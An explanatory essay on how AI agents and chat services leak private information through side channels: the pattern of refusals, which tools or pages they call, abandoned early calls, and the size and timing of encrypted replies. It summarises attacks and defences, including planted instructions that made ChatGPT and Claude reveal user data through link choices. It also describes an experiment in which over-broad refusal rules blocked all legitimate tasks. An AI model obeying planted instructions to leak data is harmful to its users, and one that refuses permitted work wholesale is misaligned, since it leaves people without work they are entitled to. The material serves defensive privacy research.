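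Database researchers met this problem long before language models. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example with three private numbers and an auditor, a program that refuses any question whose answer would reveal one of them. A user asks for the sum and learns that it is 15, then asks for the largest number and is refused. If the largest were more than 5, revealing it would be safe, because the user couldn't tell which of the three it was or what the other two were. If it were exactly 5, all three would have to be 5. The auditor would refuse only in that case, so its refusal reveals all three numbers.

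### Refusing uniformly

An agent could keep its refusals from leaking data by refusing in the same way whether or not it has anything to hide. According to Shmatikov's slides, refusals reveal nothing about the data if a simulator could reproduce the auditor's decisions from the questions and earlier answers alone. In the example, the auditor would have to refuse the second question whenever the numbers add up to 15, because it can't check whether they are equal without looking at them. It would therefore also withhold the answer in every case where giving it was safe.

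The takeover assistant would likewise have to refuse every question about acquisitions, including questions about false rumours that it could otherwise deny. The firm would also need to adopt the rule before it had a deal to conceal, since a ban introduced the week after the memo would itself be a clue. The results of Serpa and colleagues suggest that a model with access to the secret may apply the rule unevenly, so it is safer to let software that cannot read the memo decide which questions to refuse.

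To avoid leaking data through omission, the assistant would likewise have to decline every request to correct an outsider's list, or leave all the entries unchanged, whatever it knew about them.

A refusal rule can be so broad that it prevents all useful work. In one experiment, Shim and colleagues blocked every message or edit intended for a recipient without prior approval. Only 1.3 percent of items leaked in a test with disguised requests, but the agents completed none of their legitimate tasks. This result is extreme because no recipient in the simulation had prior approval and the owners of the data ignored requests for permission. Patil and colleagues' agents refused more selectively and remained more useful. But the attacker in their tests followed a plan written in advance, so the results are little guide to what a more flexible attacker could learn from the pattern of refusals.

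*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a less drastic method for questions about sums, maximums and similar statistics. The auditor works out what each refusal would reveal and accounts for it in later decisions. This is possible when the data are numbers and the rules for refusing are exact. A language model's refusals follow no such rules, so software cannot reliably calculate what they imply.

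Another option is to answer as if the secret didn't exist. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) belongs to a line of database research that treats data as confidential only if the system's answers match those it would give if the database didn't contain the secrets. The takeover assistant could meet this standard by replying to every question about acquisitions that the firm has announced none. This reply is true whatever the memo contains, and the assistant can write it, like the manager's summary, without the memo in the conversation. An employee who asks about a false rumour gets a polite, accurate reply but doesn't find out that the rumour is false.

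## Which tool the agent calls, and whether it calls one

An assistant that gives every employee the same careful reply about acquisitions can still reveal a planned deal by booking a meeting with the takeover lawyers. This is an implicit flow, because the decision to book reveals the secret even though the booking request doesn't contain it. Costa and colleagues' label tracking permits such flows.

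Two studies from late 2026 measured how much an outside observer can learn from an agent's calls. In one, the observer did only moderately better than guessing, while in the other it worked out most of what the user had asked.

### How a decision carries information

A decision reveals something about a secret if a different secret would have made that decision more or less likely. For a yes-or-no secret, the observer's odds change as follows:

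odds of yes after the action = odds of yes before × P(action | yes) / P(action | no)

Suppose the calendar company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the firm is planning a takeover. The assistant books these lawyers 90 percent of the time when the firm is planning a takeover and 2 percent of the time when it isn't, because the lawyers occasionally do other work for the firm. A booking is 45 times as likely if the firm is planning a takeover, so it raises the company's estimate from 5 to about 70 percent. If no booking arrives, the estimate falls to about 0.5 percent.

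If the assistant would search the news for Halden equally often with and without a deal, the ratio of the two frequencies is 1, and an observer who sees the search learns nothing about whether there is a deal.

An outside service can observe several features of an agent's decisions:

- Destination: a booking with a takeover law firm points to a different secret from a booking with an employment lawyer.
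- Order: a customer on Halden's website would probably open the product pages first. An assistant that starts with the rules on shareholder votes looks more like a buyer of the company.
- Number: one look at Halden's accounts is ordinary interest in a competitor, but thirty in a week is not.
- Absence: suppose the assistant asks a market-data company about the same five competitors every Monday. If it stops asking about Halden because the memo contains better figures, the company may notice the gap.

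A missing call reveals something only to an observer who expected one. The market-data company can notice a missing call because it has records from months of Mondays to compare against. The operator of a website that the assistant has never visited learns nothing from another day without a visit.

These observers don't need to break into anything. *ToolMinimize* (2026), which describes a system for reducing what agents send to their tools, considers tool operators who do their job properly but keep and analyse the data they receive, company proxies that decrypt outgoing traffic, and aggregators that combine an agent's calls to several tools in one session.

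### Six behaviours and how well an observer can read them

Liang and colleagues compared six behaviours that a website can observe. In each trial, an agent needed one of four kinds of information, and the observer tried to identify it from a single behaviour. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. In the table, k is the number of possibilities the observer wants to tell apart, m is the number of pages whose order it sees, and b is the number of time intervals or size ranges it can distinguish.

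| Behaviour | Most it can convey | Signal appeared | Read correctly when it appeared | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request arrives | 1 bit | 95.8% | 89.6% | Missed requests |
| Which page the agent opens | log₂ k bits | 98.7% | 93.8% | Options that resemble each other |
| How many requests arrive | log₂ k bits | 90.2% | 73.5% | Stored copies and merged duplicates |
| The order of requests | log₂ m! bits | 94.1% | 67.9% | Requests sent in parallel |
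| When a request arrives | log₂ b bits | 87.3% | 58.6% | Varying delays |
| How much data the agent requests | log₂ b bits | 41.5% | 62.4% | Agents that fetch whole files |

The agent's choice of page was the most reliable signal, and it required only one request. Whether the agent made a request at all was nearly as accurate a signal, but each round could distinguish only two possibilities, so distinguishing four took two rounds.

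Theoretical capacity is a poor guide to how much an observer learns. The order of three pages can convey up to log₂ 3! = 2.58 bits, more than the 2 bits in a choice among four pages, yet observers read it much less accurately. If wrong readings are spread evenly across the other three possibilities, an observer with 93.8 percent accuracy learns about 1.57 bits per observed choice. The 58.6 percent accuracy for timing corresponds to about 0.37 bits.

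More options don't necessarily reveal more, either. When Liang and colleagues raised the number of pages from 4 to 16, the theoretical maximum doubled to 4 bits, but accuracy fell to 50 percent, so by the same calculation the observer learned about 1.05 bits. With 16 options that overlapped in meaning, accuracy was only 13 percent.

### An observer who only watches

*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests an observer who sees an agent's calls but can't influence them. Its benchmark, PrivacyTrace, contains 1,000 synthetic people, each with 17 attributes. These include age, religion, occupation, health conditions and four identifiers: name, email address, phone number and government number.

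An agent carried out one task for each person in each of four areas: travel, health, shopping and career learning. It used real tools from 25 servers and made 67,950 calls over the 4,000 runs. A language model then had to guess all 17 attributes from a record of the calls, without the conversation.

| What the observer had | Attributes inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| Only the list of attributes to guess | 17.97% |
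| Tool names and the order of calls in one task | 14.53% |
| The same, with the results that the tools returned | 24.54% |
| The same, with the arguments but not the results | 27.71% |
| All of these for one task | 26.25% |
| All of these for four tasks by the same person | 32.77% |

With the full record of one task, the observer inferred 26.25 percent of the attributes, about 8 percentage points more than by guessing. Three other models in the observer's role scored between 25 and 28 percent. Linking a person's four tasks raised the score, which supports the concern about aggregators. Duan and colleagues also found that, on the same cases, an operator who saw only the calls to its own server scored about 3 points lower than one who saw the whole task.

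The observer recovered exact identifiers in only 35 of 16,000 attempts, getting 34 names and one phone number. These attempts make up 4 of every 17, so they pull the average down. For the remaining attributes, the observer was right about 34 percent of the time, compared with about 23.5 percent for guessing alone, assuming that guessing recovers almost no identifiers.

A real observer can also choose which attributes to guess. In a separate test, the model first selected about 17 percent of the attributes as supported by the calls, and its guesses for those were right about 46 percent of the time. That accuracy would be useful to an advertiser, but it is a weak basis for conclusions about one person.

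The most important result for leakage through decisions is that tool names and the order of calls gave a lower score than no information at all (second row of the table). An ideal observer could have ignored them and done no worse than guessing, so the model must have drawn wrong conclusions from weak clues. The result shows that nearly all the measurable gain came from what the agent wrote to the tools and what the tools returned, but it doesn't prove that the choice of tool contains no information.

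Some of that gain therefore comes from explicit flows. If an agent asks a weather service about the city where its user lives, the call's argument contains the secret. Other inferences are less direct, as when requested travel times suggest that a user observes a particular religion. PrivacyTrace doesn't separate the direct cases from the indirect ones.

Tool names probably revealed little because people use general tools, such as web search and weather lookups, whatever they believe or do. Opening a takeover law firm's calendar would reveal more, because there are few reasons to do it.

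Duan and colleagues suggest disguising queries, exposing less of each call and keeping sessions separate, but they tested none of these defences. A system like *ToolMinimize*, which rewrites arguments, would address the largest source of leakage in their results, but the operator would still see which tool the agent called.

The destinations an agent contacts reveal more when it browses the web freely. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that visit 70 to 140 web domains while researching a subject. Their observer was on the network, like an internet service provider, and saw only which addresses the agent contacted and when.

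By the paper's measure, the observer recovered more than 73 percent of the knowledge contained in users' requests. Over several sessions, it inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits with high accuracy. Because the observer also used the timing of visits, these figures don't measure how much the choice of sites reveals on its own. Visiting a narrower range of sites or disguising the record of visits made the attack 29 percent less effective on average.

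### An observer who offers the choices

In the main experiment of Liang and colleagues, the observer is a website the agent visits while working. It can't see the user's question or the agent's traffic to other sites, but it controls which pages it offers the agent. The page the agent opens then reveals information the observer was seeking.

The researchers tested four agents, including OpenAI's Codex, each with three language models. The agents researched 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, on subjects such as health, debt and immigration. The researchers had identified the main concepts in each question. The observer tried to reconstruct the question from the agent's page choices alone.

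They scored the result with two measures. Precision is the share of the observer's concepts that were right, and recall is the share of the true concepts that it found. F1 combines them, and for a single question it is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A closely related concept, such as "endocrine disease" for "type 2 diabetes", scored half a point. On average, precision was 0.87, recall was 0.92 and F1 was 0.89.

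Control tests on Codex with GPT-5.5 show that the agent's choices were the source of the leak. The observer scored 0.81, with failed runs counted as zero. When the researchers replaced the agent's choices with random ones, the score fell to 0.10. An observer that knew only the general subject area scored 0.13.

The main figure of 0.89 excludes the 6 percent of runs in which the observer saw no usable choices. Counting those runs as zero would reduce it to about 0.84. A larger uncertainty is how often agents would reach such a website on the open web, since Liang and colleagues placed links to it on pages that the agents had opened in earlier trial runs. The experiment therefore measures only what the observer learns once an agent arrives.

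The observer also recovered concepts much better for some subjects than for others, scoring 0.93 for finance but 0.63 for technology. In a second test, with 378 conversational turns from 26 invented people, the observer combined choices from several turns into a profile of each person. The average F1 for facts about the person was 0.80, but individual results ranged from zero to above 0.9. With one agent, the observer learned nothing from a quarter of the conversations.

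### Why existing defences barely changed the result

Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with four defences. Spotlighting marks text from the web so that the model is less likely to follow instructions in it. The Firewalls defence filters what enters and leaves the tools. Task Shield checks whether each action serves the user's task. The fourth was FIDES, the label-tracking system of Costa and colleagues. None of the four changed the average F1 by more than 0.03.

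Filtering outgoing content failed because the requests contained no private text, and checking the purpose of each action failed because the pages were relevant to the user's task.

In its simplest form, FIDES should have blocked these requests, because a web address is an argument and takes the conversation's secret label. The version in this experiment evidently let most of them through, since the observer still saw usable choices in 92 percent of runs on the Stack Exchange questions. A firm could choose stricter settings, but its agents could then do little research.

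Restrictions on web addresses have a similar gap. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a rule under which ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. Otherwise, ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user. This prevents an attacker from leaking a user's email address by making the agent add it to a link, because the crawler would not have found the resulting web address.

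But Halden's page on shareholder votes is public too, and the rule would let the takeover assistant open it. OpenAI promises only to prevent leaks "through the URL itself", which doesn't cover what the assistant's choice of public page could reveal. A more drastic option is to limit outbound network requests, as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does to make data theft harder (Willison, 2026).

### Why the two studies differ so much

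The F1 of 0.89 and the success rate of 26.25 percent come from observers with different powers and goals, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

| | PrivacyTrace | Liang and colleagues' main test |
|---|---|---|
| Observer's role | Reads a record of the calls | Offers the pages from which the agent chooses |
| What it tries to learn | 17 lasting attributes of the user | The subject of the current question |
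| Attributes or concepts it can leave out | None | Any it is unsure about |
| Runs that give it nothing | Count as wrong | Left out of the main score |
| Score | 26.25% correct | F1 of 0.89 |
| Score without the agent's choices or calls | 17.97% correct | F1 of 0.13, in a test of one agent and model |

Control over the options probably matters most. In the formula for the observer's odds, an action is revealing when its probability differs greatly from one secret to another. An observer who writes the options can create such differences. For example, an agent that needs information about debt will nearly always open a page about debt rather than one about immigration. A passive observer sees only the calls the task requires, many of which would be the same for a different user.

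The secrets also differ in how much they affect the agent's choices. A user's question directly determines which page is useful, while a user's religion or education affects most tasks slightly or not at all. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liang and colleagues' observer also recovered facts about the person when the conversations touched on those facts.

They ran Jeong and colleagues' passive method on the same tasks, which gives some evidence that the observer's control matters. The passive method scored an F1 of 0.73 on the single questions, where it had to identify only a broad subject area, and 0.08 on the conversations. The comparison is rough because the methods look for different things, and neither study varied the observer's control while keeping everything else the same.

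For the takeover firm, the calendar company resembles the observer in PrivacyTrace, since it receives requests but doesn't shape them, though one request to a takeover lawyer reveals far more than a weather search. Halden could become the more powerful kind of observer by using its website to shape what the assistant requests. If it suspected an approach, it could publish one page for investors and another for suppliers and see which one the assistant opened.

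### Fetching pages regardless of the secret

Since inspecting the requests doesn't help, Liang and colleagues tried to make them depend less on the user's private information. Their defence, Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval, changes how the agent reads the web:

1. When the agent reaches an external page, the software downloads everything that page links to, whatever the user has asked.
2. The agent chooses what to read from these local copies, so the website can't see the choice.
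3. If the agent needs something that isn't among the copies, the software requests it together with randomly selected pages, in random order.

If the software downloads the same pages whatever the secret is, the ratio in the odds formula is 1 and the requests reveal nothing about it. The takeover assistant could download the same pages about all five competitors every Monday. Halden would see the weekly visits but couldn't tell whether the assistant had read what it downloaded.

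In the experiment, the defence cut the F1 for Stack Exchange questions from 0.89 to 0.39, almost entirely by lowering precision from 0.87 to 0.29. Recall stayed at 0.91 because the software still requested the pages for the true concepts, but the observer could no longer tell which of the requested pages those were.

An F1 of 0.39 is well above the roughly 0.1 in the control tests, so the requests still revealed something. One likely reason is that the request in the third step includes the page the agent needs. The agent's path to the website also depends on the user's question.

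Liang and colleagues do not report testing the defence against an observer who knows about it and adapts. Such an observer might compare many sessions to pick out the user's real interests, which recur more often than the random additions. The figure of 0.39 therefore applies only to the observer they tested, and the defence may work less well against others.

The main drawback is extra traffic. Pages per Stack Exchange question rose from 6.5 to 27.9, while model processing time and the amount of text the model handled each rose by about 30 percent. That may be acceptable for research on public websites, but it would be expensive where a data provider charges for each request.

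The method also works only for reading. An assistant can download pages about five companies and ignore four, but it can't book meetings with five law firms and attend one. If an action has consequences outside the agent, hiding it among other actions means carrying those out too.

### Calls the agent makes too early

Downloading pages in advance can protect a secret if the choice of pages doesn't depend on the secret. Agents also make calls in advance to save time, and these calls can reveal more than the finished task would.

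Some systems predict which tool calls the agent will need and send them early to avoid waiting for each tool to reply. If a prediction is wrong, they discard the results. In *Ghost Tool Calls*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) name these abandoned calls "ghost tool calls".

In their example, a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent sends three requests before it has settled on a plan:

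- e₁, a search for tenants' rights when ending a lease
- e₂, a search for available apartments nearby
- e₃, a request for current personal loan rates

It uses only the result of e₁. The issued trace S is the record of everything the agent sent, and the committed trace C contains only what it used:

S = (e₁, e₂, e₃) and C = (e₁).

For an observer i, let Oᵢ(S) be what that observer actually saw and Oᵢ(C) what it would have seen if the agent had made only the calls it used. The extra exposure is

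Δᵢ = Oᵢ(S) \ Oᵢ(C),

where the backslash means everything in the first set that isn't in the second. The search company learns about the apartment search, and the loan company learns that someone asked about rates. Together these suggest a user who wants to move and may need money, although the user mentioned neither. The inference came from the model and may be wrong, but the companies now hold it.

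The takeover assistant could make the same mistake. After reading the memo, it might look up the lawyers' free hours while the finance director is still typing. If the director then asks only for a summary, the assistant makes no booking, but the calendar company has already received the query about the lawyers' hours.

Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no later clean-up can undo this. The observer records the call on its own systems when it arrives, before the agent's software decides to abandon the call. The software can then delete its own log or cancel a change to a file, but it can't remove an entry from the calendar company's log. Limiting early calls to tools that only read data doesn't help either, because a search still reveals to the search company what the agent was looking for.

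To measure the leak, researchers used 30 hand-written tasks, each with a different sensitive subject. They gave a language model the tool calls that an outside provider would see and had it pick the subject from a list of 30. Random guessing would be right about 3 percent of the time. They ran each task three times, first with fixed plans and then with a language model planning the calls.

| Policy | Subject identified, fixed plans | Subject identified, model plans the calls |
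|---|---|---|
| No early calls | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Early calls without protection | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Early calls, with the log cleaned afterwards | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Early calls only to tools that read data | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Sensitive arguments rewritten before sending | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Call answered by a local substitute | 0.42 | 0.00 |

In the tests with fixed plans, the agent used the same calls under every policy, so the rise from 0.44 to 0.97 comes from the calls it abandoned. Cleaning the log made no difference, as predicted. Rewriting the calls' arguments removed most of the increase, and using a local substitute removed all of it. The difference between 0.42 and 0.44 is two trials out of 90 and is probably due to chance.

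Refusing to send any sensitive call early also brought the rate back to 0.44, but it eliminated most of the time savings because hardly any early calls remained.

When a model planned the calls, early calls raised the rate by 0.15 instead of 0.52. In a larger test with 150 tasks, the rate was 0.104 with early calls and 0.080 without them, a difference close to what chance could produce. The experiment with fixed plans clearly shows that abandoned calls can leak data, but how much they leak in ordinary use is uncertain.

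The rates of 0.04 and 0.00 should also be interpreted carefully, because they are lower than the rate with no early calls. In the prototype, when an agent needed the result of an early call, it kept the local substitute's answer, so the outside provider never received the request. These policies therefore also hid calls that the agent actually used. They appeared to lower answer quality only slightly on 30 tasks, where a model scored it at 0.79 with either policy and 0.83 without early calls, and the margins of error overlapped.

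In the larger experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues also tested a policy modeled on FIDES. The policy allowed searches on a sensitive subject to go to destinations that the rules listed as suitable for that subject. It gave no measurable benefit: the observer identified the subject in 13.1 percent of runs, compared with 10.4 percent without protection.

Hiding the tool names made no difference in the tests, which agrees with the PrivacyTrace results. The arguments passed to the tools were enough to identify the subject, and web addresses that named a topic added to the leak.

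### What the soundness theorem assumes

The two effective policies belong to a system that checks every call before it leaves the agent. It can send the call unchanged, rewrite it, answer it locally, hold it until the agent is sure it needs the result, or block it. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this check keeps any field with a forbidden label out of Δᵢ, provided that three assumptions hold:

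- Every call passes through the check, and no log, cache or automatic retry receives the raw data first.
- The labels correctly describe each argument, destination and type of action.
- Rewritten calls and local substitutes really do leave out the forbidden information.

The theorem needs every one of these assumptions, and the prototype doesn't satisfy the one about labels. Its labeling program follows fixed rules. The researchers compared the program's labels on 394 calls with those of a stronger language model. Its F1, averaged over the possible labels, was 0.59 for destinations and only 0.10 for the sensitivity of arguments. The comparison between policies is still fair because they all used the same labels, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the prototype.

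Even with perfect labels, the guarantee covers only the labeled contents of a call and its destination. The recipient of a rewritten call can still see that the agent made it and when. The theorem also assumes that the company running the language model is trustworthy.

In these tests, early calls reduced the typical waiting time by 5.4 percent with one search tool and by 12.3 percent when each task involved at least three early calls at once. A firm with secrets like the takeover memo could therefore turn early calls off and lose little speed.

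### Whether this has happened outside the laboratory

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an outsider learning a secret from an agent's ordinary choice of tool or page. That is weak evidence of safety, because a website can log the pages an agent opens just as it does for any visitor, and the agent's owner has no access to that log.

Researchers have used this route to extract data from real products. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, a researcher extracted data from ChatGPT through its choice among fixed links, even though ChatGPT could no longer add data to a link. Willison (2026) describes a similar flaw in Claude, which Anthropic has since closed, that let another researcher obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Both were deliberate attacks rather than side effects of ordinary work, since the researcher planted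 instructions that made the agent reveal data through its choices.

OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) states in its summary of the flaw that thefts had already occurred. The summary is labeled "AI generated" and gives no example, so it isn't good evidence of a real theft.

The closest real incident came to light in 2025, when users' ChatGPT prompts appeared in Google Search Console, a service that shows website owners which searches led to their pages. heise's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* reports that ChatGPT had probably sent the prompts to Google as searches. OpenAI did not confirm this, but said it had fixed a temporary error that affected a small number of searches. The users had done nothing to share their prompts, and TechSpot reports that any site owner whose page ranked for the search terms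 could read them. This was an explicit flow, because the site owners saw the prompts' actual words.

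## The timing and length of messages

Even on an encrypted connection, an eavesdropper learns that there is a deal if they can use message length to distinguish the general counsel's page of advice from a two-line reply.

### Why encryption doesn't hide size

Most web services encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, describe how the size of an encrypted message depends on the size of the original:

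size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

Here the plaintext is the original message, the ciphertext is its encrypted form, and C is a small constant. Some ciphers work in fixed blocks and round the size up, typically to a multiple of 16 bytes, while others don't round. Encryption protects only the content of a message, so revealing its length isn't a flaw.

If a service sends a reply in one piece, the observer learns roughly how long it is. Most chat services stream their replies instead. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the service sends each token, or a few together, as soon as they are ready. The observer then gets a long list of sizes and arrival times for a single reply.

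Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*, worked out how to infer text length from packet sizes for the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its web chatbot, each packet contained 102 bytes of fixed overhead, so a 107-byte packet would hold a five-character token. In its API, the interface that other programs use, each token came with 264 bytes of overhead. An 804-byte packet therefore held three tokens totalling 12 characters, because 804 − (3 × 264) = 12.

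### What each signal reveals

Token lengths give clues to the wording of a reply. Many sentences fit any given series of lengths, but few are likely in context, and a language model can pick out the likely ones. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky used this method in 2024 to reconstruct parts of an assistant's replies from encrypted traffic. According to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, the researchers reported reconstructing 29 percent of replies and inferring the topic of 55 percent under ideal conditions. Cloudflare also notes that the attacker cannot check whether a reconstruction is correct.

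The length of a reply can reveal a decision even if the service sends it all at once. A model takes longer to write more tokens, so an observer can estimate the length from the response time. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie used this method in 2024 to infer the target language of a translation and the category a model had assigned to a text, and the general counsel's reply leaks in the same way.

The gaps between packets show how predictable the text is. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that many services use speculative decoding to save time. A small model drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step. If the text is predictable, the main model accepts most of the draft and the reply arrives faster. Carlini and Nasr showed in 2024 that someone on the network could use these differences in timing to infer properties of a conversation.

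Shared caches can reveal the contents of other users' prompts. When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, a service can reuse stored computation and start replying sooner. Another user can send a guess and see whether the reply starts unusually quickly. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this attack in 2024. Encrypting or padding the victim's traffic doesn't prevent it, because the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's network connection.

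Delaying only the first token of a cached reply may not hide that the cache was used, because the model keeps writing during the delay. *Mirage* (2026), which describes a defence against cache-timing attacks, notes that several pieces of text can pile up and then arrive in a burst, with short gaps between them that reveal the cached reply. The defence therefore also controls the timing of the later pieces. It delays only traffic that looks like an attack, so ordinary users don't have to wait.

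### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, ran the largest published test of commercial services. They asked whether an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, could tell when a user asked about one sensitive topic.

The researchers prepared 100 ways of asking whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. To stop caches from affecting the results, they randomly inserted extra spaces so that no two prompts were identical. They recorded only the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies.

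The researchers then trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples, to recognise replies about money laundering. They held back a fifth of the phrasings for testing, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by memorising the traffic for particular questions.

McDonald and Bar Or score a classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, which measures how well it ranks conversations by suspicion. As the observer moves down the list from the most suspicious conversation, recall rises because the observer has found more of the target conversations, but precision usually falls because more of the others are mixed in. The score averages precision over all levels of recall. It is 100 percent if every conversation about money laundering ranks above every other conversation. McDonald and Bar Or put random guessing at 50 percent.

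The paper reports that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98 percent, but its results table lists only 12 above 98 percent and 17 above 97 percent. Mistral Large's score rounds to 100 percent. Google's Gemini models scored between 81.9 and 84.0 percent, and one of Amazon's Nova models had the lowest score, 71.2 percent.

Packet sizes revealed more than timing for most models. One type of classifier scored 100 percent on Mistral Large using sizes alone and 64.3 percent using timing alone. On Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six tokens at a time, the same type of classifier scored about 80 percent using either signal alone and 91.2 percent using both.

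### Finding one conversation in 10,000

As with the detectors of reworded secrets, false alarms matter more when the target is rare. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, projected precision was 100 percent when an observer sought only 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations. When the observer sought half of them, precision stayed at 100 percent for eight of these models but fell to 10.5 percent for four others.

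A single false alarm in a test with about 2,340 harmless conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions, would produce the figure of 10.5 percent. The projections of 100 percent therefore seem to depend on finding no false alarms in a test of about this size. If the true false-alarm rate were one in 1,000, such a test would still find none about one time in ten. But in real traffic, only 2 percent of the conversations flagged by an observer who found a fifth of the targets would be real targets. Luck is unlikely to explain projections of 100 percent for 17 models, but the test was too small to establish perfect precision for any one of them.

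McDonald and Bar Or advise reading their results conservatively, because real traffic is more varied and networks add noise. But they think an actual observer could do better by collecting more training data or watching the same person over several conversations. In an extended test on 121,111 GPT-4o conversations, the score kept rising as they added training data. They tested only single questions and one target topic.

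Providers have since replaced the tested models with newer ones, and several have changed how they send replies, so the scores describe services as they were in 2025. Any service that streams text, whatever model it uses, still reveals the size and timing of what it sends unless it disguises them.

### Padding, batching and injected packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. Random padding adds meaningless text of varying length to each piece of a reply. Batching sends several tokens together, which hides each token's length and leaves fewer timing gaps to measure. Packet injection adds fake packets at random times.

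| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Cost to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data for each token |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in chunks |
| Injected packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

All three results are for GPT-4o mini. Microsoft hosted the model in the padding test, and OpenAI hosted it in the other two. McDonald and Bar Or chose it for their summary because it was vulnerable and hard to defend, so the defences may help other models more. In a test that used only packet sizes, injection cut the score for DeepSeek-R1 from 87.8 to 70.8 percent but made no useful difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

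The evidence on batching tokens is mixed. McDonald and Bar Or simulated it by merging packets in recorded traffic, and batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested. But Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored about 99 percent against them in the main test.

A fall of four or five points can matter more than it seems when the target conversations are rare. Microsoft's version of GPT-4o scored 90.1 percent in the main test, and its projected precision was never above about 1 percent. McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques. However, Microsoft's GPT-4o mini scored 93.4 percent without padding in the main test, close to its score with padding in the later one. Its projected precision in the main test was still 100 percent for an observer who wanted to find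 only 5 percent of the target conversations.

These defences also do little to hide the general counsel's answer. Suppose a two-line reply has 40 tokens, a one-page reply has 600, and the service adds between 0 and 31 random bytes to each token. At an average of 15.5 bytes per token, the short reply grows by about 620 bytes and the long one by about 9,300, so the long reply is still about 15 times as large. With batching, it also still has about 15 times as many packets.

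### Sending at a constant rate

A service could instead make every packet the same size and send one at fixed intervals, whether or not it has new text. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) explains that partial measures are weaker because padding packets to a fixed size doesn't change their timing and delaying them doesn't change their size. Using both fixed sizes and a constant rate removes both kinds of variation, so an observer has no token lengths or gaps to analyse.

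McDonald and Bar Or accept that sending packets of equal size at a constant rate gives strong protection, but they prefer packet injection because it doesn't delay the text. At a constant rate, a token that is ready early must wait for the next packet, and the service sends an empty packet when no token is ready. Because every packet is the same size, short tokens take up as much room as long ones.

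Hiding the total length adds more traffic. If the service sends one token every 50 milliseconds, the 600-token reply takes 30 seconds and the 40-token reply takes two. To make the two look the same, the service would have to send empty packets for 28 seconds after the short reply ends, which would multiply that reply's traffic by 15.

Padding every reply up to one of a few standard lengths uses less bandwidth. With four standard lengths, the total length reveals at most two bits per reply. That is still enough to reveal the takeover memo's answer, so the firm would have to pad both possible replies to the same standard length. It could also stop streaming and send each reply in one padded piece after a fixed wait, if its staff would tolerate the delay.

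Some systems let the operator choose a point between these extremes. McDonald and Bar Or describe NetShaper, which adjusts packet sizes and timing at regular intervals. It provides a mathematical privacy guarantee, which the operator can weaken to reduce overhead.

### What providers changed

Cloudflare added random padding in March 2024 in response to the work on token lengths. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying other providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November to give them time to respond. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding similar to Cloudflare's. Some providers declined to act, and others never replied despite several reminders.

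Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already batching tokens when McDonald and Bar Or ran their tests. The researchers suspect the companies did this to reduce network traffic or screen updates, not for security.

A provider's defences don't necessarily protect people who use its models through another company's product. Suppose the takeover firm's assistant runs on a model from a provider that pads its traffic. The assistant's own server removes the padding and forwards the reply to the general counsel one token at a time, so an eavesdropper in the office can measure the length of each token.

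Zhang and colleagues found this problem when they examined seven common ways of deploying language models. They considered only one fully defended, the chatbots that large companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google host themselves. These chatbots combined batching with padding, so an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. The researchers did not attack them, but in the other six deployments they tried to identify which of ten topics a conversation was about, using medical and legal questions. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

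| Deployment | Existing protection | Medical topic identified | Legal topic identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | None | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API | One to three tokens per packet | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o's API | About two tokens per packet | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| A chatbot built on a GPT model | Batching, but only as far as the chatbot's server | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| A simulated chatbot | Padding, but only as far as the chatbot's server | 91.6% | 89.6% |
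| A simulated API | Several tokens per packet | 87.4% | 85.6% |

The two GPT rows show that batching made topics harder to identify in the API's traffic, but that much of this benefit disappeared when the chatbot's extra server sent users one token at a time.

### How much text an observer can recover

Zhang and colleagues' system, NetEcho, also tries to recover the conversation itself. It finds earlier conversations that produced similar traffic, and a language model then writes text that matches their subject and the observed lengths. The observer must know which application the victim is using and have collected thousands of examples from it. Zhang and colleagues spent about $55 on queries to commercial models, plus the cost of running their own hardware.

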